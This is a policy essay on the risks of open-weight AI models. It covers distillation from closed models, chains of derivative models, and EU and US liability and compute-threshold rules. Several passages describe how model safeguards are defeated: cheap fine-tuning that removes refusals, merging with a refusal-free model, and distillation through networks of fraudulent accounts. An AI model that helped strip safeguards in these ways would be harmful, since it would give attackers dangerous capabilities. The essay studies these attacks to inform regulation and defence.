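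Distillation can also affect how a closed developer judges its own failures. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around Claude's cyber safeguards measures how far a method takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A method that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have rated highly, but the same method would rate zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. This comparison is sensible for a single incident. But if Claude's answers help an open-weight model learn to find a certain kind of flaw, that model becomes one of the tools attackers already have, and later failures of Claude's safeguards will look less serious partly because of Claude's own answers.

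A developer could study the problem directly by training an existing open-weight model on answers its own closed model gives with safeguards on, then measuring the open-weight model's dangerous skills before and after. Like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, this would give only a lower bound, but it would provide a measurement to replace an argument about other companies' motives.

### Countermeasures

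Closed developers mainly try to detect distillation by looking for patterns across many requests. Tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis are suspicious when they come from coordinated accounts, even though any one of them would look ordinary. Anthropic has built tools to detect such patterns, tightened its checks on the account types distillers exploit most, and begun sharing warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies. Bans alone haven't worked well, because new accounts replace the banned ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

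Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training by withholding the full reasoning or giving suspected distillers weaker answers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

Errors are a serious problem for this approach. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 legitimate customers, or about 11 customers for every distiller. Customers who lose their accounts can appeal, but those who are given subtly worse code or medical information may never find out.

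Detection also works best against very large campaigns. The Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers, which a single busy customer might generate through normal use.

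## Who answers for a derivative

A model distilled from a closed system may be only the start of a chain, because anyone who downloads it can change it again. In a hypothetical example, an American company hosts a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train (operations are single calculations, the usual unit of training compute). Another company collects 200,000 of the model's answers about science and programming and uses them to help train an open-weight model, which takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations. It publishes the weights under a permissive licence. A biology start-up then fine-tunes the open model on research papers and its own laboratory results, which takes another 4 × 10²³ operations and costs about $450,000, and publishes the new weights to attract customers.

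A hobbyist then merges the start-up's model with another derivative of the same base model. Somebody had trained that derivative to carry out long tasks and removed its refusals. A second hobbyist quantizes the merged model so that it runs on a gaming computer. Finally, a small French firm connects this version to a search engine and sells it to veterinary laboratories as an assistant.

| Link | What they know | What they still control | What nobody has tested |
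|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | How its own model behaves | Its hosted service | How much its answers add to the open model's dangerous skills |
| Open developer | Test results for its own model and any versions it fine-tuned | Its next release | The model after training on the start-up's data |
| Start-up | Its laboratory data and its model's skill at biology | Its next release | That skill with refusals removed |
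| First hobbyist | Which two models went into the merge | Their own upload page | What the two models can do in combination |
| Second hobbyist | Speed and text quality | Their own upload page | Whether compression changed what the model refuses |
| French firm | What its customers ask | Its own product, including any filters | What the model can do with a search engine |

The merge is the most worrying step. The start-up may have found that its model refuses dangerous requests, and the model the hobbyist added may know little specialised biology, but neither fact rules out a merged model that has the knowledge and is willing to share it. The hobbyist has no biologists to ask and may never have thought about biological weapons.

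Control is also weakest over the models that have accumulated the most changes. An export order can lead a developer to switch off its own models, but it couldn't switch off the hobbyist's merge. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two Claude models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide.

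### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm on a large scale. Its provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason. This rule is right for open weights because users can remove the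 safeguards.

The closed developer in the example has all these duties, but only for its own model. The open developer's model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Its permissive licence also exempts the developer from writing technical documentation and, if the developer is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. But unless the Commission designates the model as posing a systemic risk, these rules don't require the developer to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

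The open-source exemptions don't cover every model that people call "open". A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires the largest companies to get separate permission, as Llama 2's did. Models with systemic risk aren't exempt under any licence.

A capable open-weight model can fall below the 10²⁵ line. One of the Commission's formulas for training compute is

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

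Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for the same chip. This is little more than a third of the threshold. The compute used to generate any private training data with other models would add to that total.

Distillation adds little to the compute count. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model and counts the compute used to generate its answers only if they aren't public. A teacher with a trillion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹² operations to generate each token. Anthropic attributed about sixteen million exchanges to three Chinese companies. Generating that many answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 3.2 × 10²² operations, or 0.3% of the threshold.

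### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used to train the original > 1/3

The start-up used 5% of the original compute, so by this measure it is not a provider. But if the open developer hadn't disclosed the original figure and the start-up couldn't estimate it, the threshold would drop to a third of 10²³ operations, and the start-up would have used twelve times that amount. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes, and an open licence would exempt it from most of that work.

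For a merged model, the Commission adds up the compute that trained all the combined weights, but the hobbyist's two models share a base. If the base counts once, the total is about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, below the systemic-risk line, but if it counts twice, the total is over 1.6 × 10²⁵, well above the line. Counting the same training twice would make little sense, but the guidelines don't rule it out.

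Hobbyists who upload models may have no duties either way, because the Act's definition of placing a model on the market covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The platform that hosts the files isn't the provider, because the guidelines assign that role to the developer who uploads them.

The French firm has duties for its finished product, though few apply yet. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that amendments published in July postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, to December 2027, and those for safety components in products to August 2028. A veterinary assistant may not count as high-risk. The firm must already make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, but this notice doesn't show whether the model has acquired a dangerous skill.

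The Commission treats a developer's changes to its own model differently. Everything the developer does after the main training run begins counts as work on the same model, and any systemic-risk duties continue. On this reading, GLM-5.3 is a continuation of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai made it by fine-tuning the earlier model. An outside company that did the same training could publish the result without these duties, as long as it stayed below the one-third threshold.

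The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is also somewhat unclear how firm the one-third compute threshold is. The guidelines call it "indicative", and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the assessment as case by case, but the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the condition for becoming a provider. This matters for people who remove safeguards, since that takes very little compute but could greatly change a model's systemic risk. A court could decide that they are providers, but the FAQ gives them little reason to expect it.

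### The EU code of practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter calls for safeguards robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users because developers can't easily monitor open weights after release. An upstream developer who follows the code has to consider derivatives in general, but nobody has to test any particular one.

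The code also contains a form of the marginal-risk argument. In a template based on it, METR (2025) drops protections against theft of a model's weights if a more capable open-weight model is already available. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but it means each stronger open release lowers the level of security that other developers need.

The European Commission lists OpenAI and Mistral among the code's signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and can show in other ways that they do.

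### California, New York and the vetoed bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using that much compute themselves, so someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals for a few thousand dollars has no duties under the law. SB 53 has no separate rule for distilled models, so in the example it covers only the closed developer.

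New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text may not reflect how the Act now treats distillation. This makes little difference in the example, because the Act's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes the start-up, the hobbyists and the French firm.

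California's legislature had earlier tried to make original developers answer for derivatives. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined derivatives to include unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model, with its own responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

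That line was 30% of the bill's threshold for an original model, close to the EU's one-third. The important difference is that below the line, SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible, while the EU guidelines don't explicitly require the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes. The European Commission implies that the provider should, because it justifies its line by arguing that the provider can't reasonably foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk.

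Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The start-up's biology model is an example, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act solves this problem.

Federal policy adds little certainty. Conner wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. It is also unclear whether the US Constitution protects model weights as speech. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

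### Why compute misses cheap changes

The modifications most likely to invalidate a safety case use a tiny share of the original model's training compute. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2's largest chat model for under $200. Restoring the biology knowledge filtered out of the *Deep Ignorance* models took roughly one six-hundredth of the training needed to reach the EU's threshold. Quantizing a model may involve no training.

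A third of gpt-oss-120b's original training, the Commission's threshold for becoming a model's provider, would cost about $1.4 million. Even the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined could therefore spend $1 million on making the model dangerous without becoming its provider.

Compute is also a poor guide to how much a change improves a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research on methods for improving models after their main training. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A fivefold increase adds four times the original compute, or twelve times the one-third threshold.

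Compute is a practical measure because people can estimate it before they start, and a high threshold spares thousands of harmless fine-tuners from paperwork. It is also a reasonable proxy for how much new data someone used, which is what matters for copyright and documentation. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may reach the threshold and calls it "primarily forward-looking". But it uses the same threshold to decide who must assess systemic risk, and that risk depends much more on what the model learns from the new data.

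One EU rule applies however little compute the provider used. The July amendments banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Because the ban concerns AI systems, it applies more clearly to a company selling an app than to someone who uploads only a model's weights.

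### Where new duties could go

Williams and colleagues expect some duties on upstream developers to be necessary. They would require these developers to work out which modifications could raise risk unacceptably and to add safeguards where feasible. A developer could also tell users how much modification its safety case allows for. The main objection is that no developer can foresee every change. The open developer in the example could have tried training its model on public biology papers, but it didn't have the start-up's laboratory results. A developer held responsible for everything others do with its model might reasonably stop publishing weights.

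A second option is to regulate people who make significant modifications. Williams and colleagues suggest covering anyone who knowingly makes a major change to the safeguards of a regulated model, or has other reasons to think that their changes created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have reduced it. This is much better targeted than a compute threshold alone, but it applies only if the original model is already regulated. If regulation began at 10²⁵ operations, the proposal would not cover the start-up or anyone after it.

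The main objection to regulating modifiers is that there are too many of them, often anonymous and spread across many countries. Small companies might give up useful work because of the cost of complying, while people who want a dangerous model would not register. Someone who weakens a model's refusals by accident may not know that the rules apply to them.

Hosting platforms are fewer and easier to find than the people who modify models. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, suggests that platforms enforce rules on uploads, for example against models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. A basic check of every upload may be feasible. At about 4,000 new repositories a day and ten minutes to install each, 28 machines running around the clock could keep up, though the largest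 models would need more. A short automated test could then show which language models no longer refuse harmful requests.

Measuring whether a model can help with a biological attack is much harder, and a platform has neither the start-up's data nor its biologists. The main objection to relying on platforms, though, is that people can publish elsewhere, as many already do. Strict duties could also lead platforms to remove models that safety researchers need.

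A public body could do the harder tests. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify who may have access to which models, partly on evidence that safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. Their scheme would keep the most capable weights private. A more modest body could test popular derivatives, much as the British and American institutes already test some original models. Since downloads are concentrated in a few thousand models, it could cover a large share of ordinary use. It would probably miss the hobbyist's merge, which might have only 50 downloads, and it would test models only after people had copied them.

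General rules such as product liability, or the EU's lighter duties for stewards of open-source software, may also apply to some of these people. Among the AI-specific options, the most useful new duty would probably fall on the start-up, which is identifiable and has a budget, biologists and the data that made the model more capable. The duty could depend on what the model was trained on instead of how much compute the training used. Anyone who commercially publishes a model trained on specialised biology data would then first have to test what it can do with its refusals removed.

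That test would also provide evidence about later models in the chain. The hobbyist's merge adds the ability to carry out long tasks, but much of the new danger comes from combining the start-up's biology knowledge with a model that refuses nothing. The start-up could measure most of that danger before publishing, without knowing about the hobbyist. It could not measure the effect of the added skill at long tasks, which probably only a platform or a public body would test.

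## What open-source software rules offer as precedent

Programmers published code they couldn't control long before anyone published model weights. A volunteer might write a small component for reading dates, and a thousand companies might build it into products the volunteer never hears about. The volunteer has usually been allowed to disclaim responsibility, leaving the companies that sell the products to deal with the consequences. Two new European laws now spell out much of this arrangement, and both cover at least some AI.

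### What a licence can disclaim

Nearly every open-source licence includes a warranty disclaimer. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, provides the software "as is" and disclaims the developers' liability for any damage arising from it. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, has similar terms but lets anyone who passes the software on offer a warranty at their own risk. A company can therefore sell guaranteed support for free software without binding the people who wrote it to that guarantee.

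This is a fair bargain between an unpaid author and a user who gets the software for free, but other people can get hurt. Suppose a clinic's assistant, built on an open model, recommends a dangerous dose for a patient who never agreed to the model's licence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. A contract can still affect which company finally bears the cost. For example, a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to reclaim compensation from that firm.

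### The Cyber Resilience Act and its stewards

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks, release products without known exploitable flaws and fix new flaws for a support period, usually at least five years. The Act doesn't apply to people who release free software without monetising it, or to programmers who contribute code to somebody else's free project.

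Some organisations fall between these groups, such as foundations that look after free software on which many companies depend. The Act calls them open-source software stewards. A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities when they ask. To the extent that it helps develop the software, it must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

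Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The stewards' duties and most of the manufacturers' other duties start on 11 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the lighter rules for stewards work.

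It is unclear whether the Act covers a bare file of weights. BCLP's *the cyber resilience acts obligations for open source software*, a law firm's guide, quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". A chat application fits that definition, but weights may not, because they are numbers that code uses. The Act also defines free software as software whose source code is openly shared, and a model's closest equivalent to source code is arguably its training data and training code. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would fail a strict definition of open source that requires the release of data.

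### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The previous version, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one includes software, and its preamble specifically mentions AI systems. But the preamble excludes pure information, including "the mere source code of software". A court may have to decide whether a model's weights are more like a working program or a file of information.

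Free and open-source software is exempt if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. When a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in it and the author is not.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

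- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

This test has no compute threshold. The biology start-up in the earlier example used too little compute to become a provider under the EU AI Act's guidelines. Under the directive, it would probably be the manufacturer of its fine-tuned model, because it made the model better at biology and published the weights to attract customers. The directive's test is a better way to decide who is responsible than a compute threshold.

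But the first condition could perversely make it easier for a developer to pass on responsibility if it never considered that somebody might remove its model's refusals. A developer that tests the model with the refusals removed has foreseen their removal. On a literal reading, removing them would then not be a substantial modification, and the person who did it would not become the manufacturer. Courts may avoid this reading, but risk assessments for open-weight models will increasingly include such tests.

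EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products placed on the market from that day. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so people injured in Austria may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

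The 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market before the deadline, so it still governs copies of gpt-oss or GLM-5.3 downloaded before then, if it covers them at all. But a company that substantially modifies one of these models and releases the result in 2027 has placed a new product on the market.

### A non-profit, a hosting company and an anonymous fine-tuner

Suppose a non-profit research institute publishes an open model and spends all its income on its mission. It is probably outside the directive and has no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it isn't acting commercially. If the model counts as free software and companies build products on it, the institute might be a steward from December 2027. It would then need a security policy, but only for attacks on the software. Neither law would require the institute to find out whether its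 model could help someone make a weapon.

A company that publishes weights to sell hosting is harder to classify. The directive treats software the same way whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, so it covers the company's paid service. It less clearly covers the free weights. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble describes an intention to monetise as a sign of commercial activity, for example through a software platform on which the manufacturer sells other services. Giving away a model to attract hosting customers looks similar. The company could reply that it charges for computing and that anyone can run the weights elsewhere without paying it. The case for treating the release as commercial seems stronger the more the company's business depends on it.

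If the directive covers the weights, the company may also be liable for derivatives. The directive treats changes that a manufacturer "authorises or consents to" as within its control, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if a substantial modification within its control caused it. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so on a broad reading the company would be responsible for every derivative. A narrower reading, limited to changes the company specifically approved, seems more likely, because under the broad one the rule about modifiers would have almost no effect in open software. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide between them.

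If an anonymous person downloads the model, removes its refusals and uploads the result for free, neither law applies, however dangerous the change, because the person is acting outside a commercial activity. National rules on negligence or crime might apply if anyone could identify the person. If the person charged for the modified model, they could become its manufacturer, but a victim still couldn't sue them without knowing who they were.

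The directive partly covers cases where the manufacturer can't be found. A victim can ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU or the distributor's own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it can't do so within a month. This probably won't help against a site like Hugging Face, because hosting free software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists platform hosts among the commercial distributors that would face liability, which seems too broad for hosts that only store free files. EU countries may, but don't have to, set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover damages from anyone.

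### What carries over to models

Open models and open-source components both end up in many products, and their authors usually can't see how people use them. The French firm that sold an assistant to veterinary laboratories knew its customers, chose the search engine and could add filters. It makes sense to hold that firm responsible for the finished product, because neither the model's original developer nor the hobbyists further up the chain could have tested it.

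The case for protecting volunteers also applies to most models. Someone who adapts a small model to a minority language for free can't afford lawyers, and would probably stop if a stranger's misuse could bankrupt them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act*, open-source groups made a similar complaint about the original proposal for the Act, saying it would have a "chilling effect".

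One of the Act's less prominent rules could be especially useful for AI. A manufacturer that finds a security flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code or documentation. A similar rule for models could require a company to tell the upstream developer when ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals or unexpectedly adds a dangerous skill. These reports would give developers better evidence for their next safety case, though they wouldn't reveal what attackers do in private.

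### Where models differ from code

The Act expects manufacturers to check the components they use. It suggests looking for a mark showing that a component meets EU rules, seeing whether it gets regular security updates, searching databases of known flaws, or running further tests. Of these, mainly further tests are likely to reveal that a fine-tuned model has lost a safeguard. A programmer can compare two versions of a program by reading the lines that changed, but two versions of a model may differ slightly in billions of numbers, with nothing to indicate which differences made the model more likely to help with an attack.

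An expert who suspects a particular part of a program can usually examine it and work out what it does, but nobody can yet do that reliably for a large model. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since hardly anyone reads all the code in a large program, and companies also use software whose source code they don't have.

Fixing flaws after release also works differently for models. When maintainers fix a flaw in a shared software component, they can't force anyone to install the update, but most users want it because the flaw exposes them to attack. Someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't want an update that restores them. Five years of security updates would therefore help an honest company that uses the model, but would do almost nothing about a copy whose refusals have been removed.

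The largest difference is that product liability is mainly about defects, and a model that correctly answers an attacker's question is, in one sense, not defective. The directive does address foreseeable misuse, but the examples in its preamble, such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child behaving as children do, are very different from a terrorist retraining a model.

A victim's lawyer could argue that easily removable safeguards are themselves a defect. The lawyer would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and so far almost no open-weight model has had them. If the court agreed, the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, because the directive rules out such a reduction when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's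 defence for scientific uncertainty wouldn't protect a developer who argued that nobody knows how to make safeguards permanent. That defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect, and researchers have known since 2023 that refusals are easy to remove.

Even if the argument succeeded, the directive wouldn't cover much of the harm people fear. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will therefore be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a model stripped of its safeguards has no claim under the directive, and neither does a company whose systems an attacker shuts down.

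### Whether developers should be liable for more

Supporters of stricter liability object that liability would fall on the wrong person. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), the paper about the MIT exercise with the 1918 influenza virus, argued that if a terrorist used a modified model to start a pandemic, the law would probably blame the unknown person who modified it, and that this was unreasonable once it was clear that people could easily make even very large models dangerous. The developer is the one party victims can find, and it chose to publish the weights knowing what others could do with them.

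Opponents reply that a developer shouldn't be held responsible for conduct it cannot stop. The same paper quotes policy analysts who wrote that "developers cannot realistically monitor for and prevent misuse once they release a model". *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* adds that broad duties of care, such as those in California's vetoed SB 1047, implicitly favour closed models.

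Developers who cannot monitor how others use a published model have a good reason not to be blamed for failing to notice misuse. This is a weaker defence of the decision to publish, since they knew beforehand that they would lose the ability to monitor. A fair rule could hold developers responsible for what they could reasonably have tested before release, such as what the model can do without refusals, and hold the people who modify it responsible for what they add later.

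Liability also gives weak incentives when the possible harm far exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a start-up has $5 million, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its expected loss is only $500. A self-interested owner wouldn't spend $50,000 on tests, although they would be worth about $100,000 to everyone else if they prevented even a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers could price the risk. Otherwise, requiring tests before release would work better than relying on the threat of lawsuits.

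Some proposals would base developers' liability on how dangerous their models are. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 plan by Wong for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The plan would give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection from liability when other people misuse them. Developers of riskier models would presumably get less protection.

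This is a better basis for an exemption than whether the publisher makes money. The commercial test suits ordinary software because it separates volunteers from companies that can afford to check their products, and most volunteers' components can do only limited harm. But a non-profit's model can be just as dangerous as a company's. A volunteer might still need expensive tests to find out whether their model qualifies for this exemption. A workable rule could treat small models and ordinary adaptations as low-risk by default, and require evidence only for unusually capable models and for cases like the biology start-up's.
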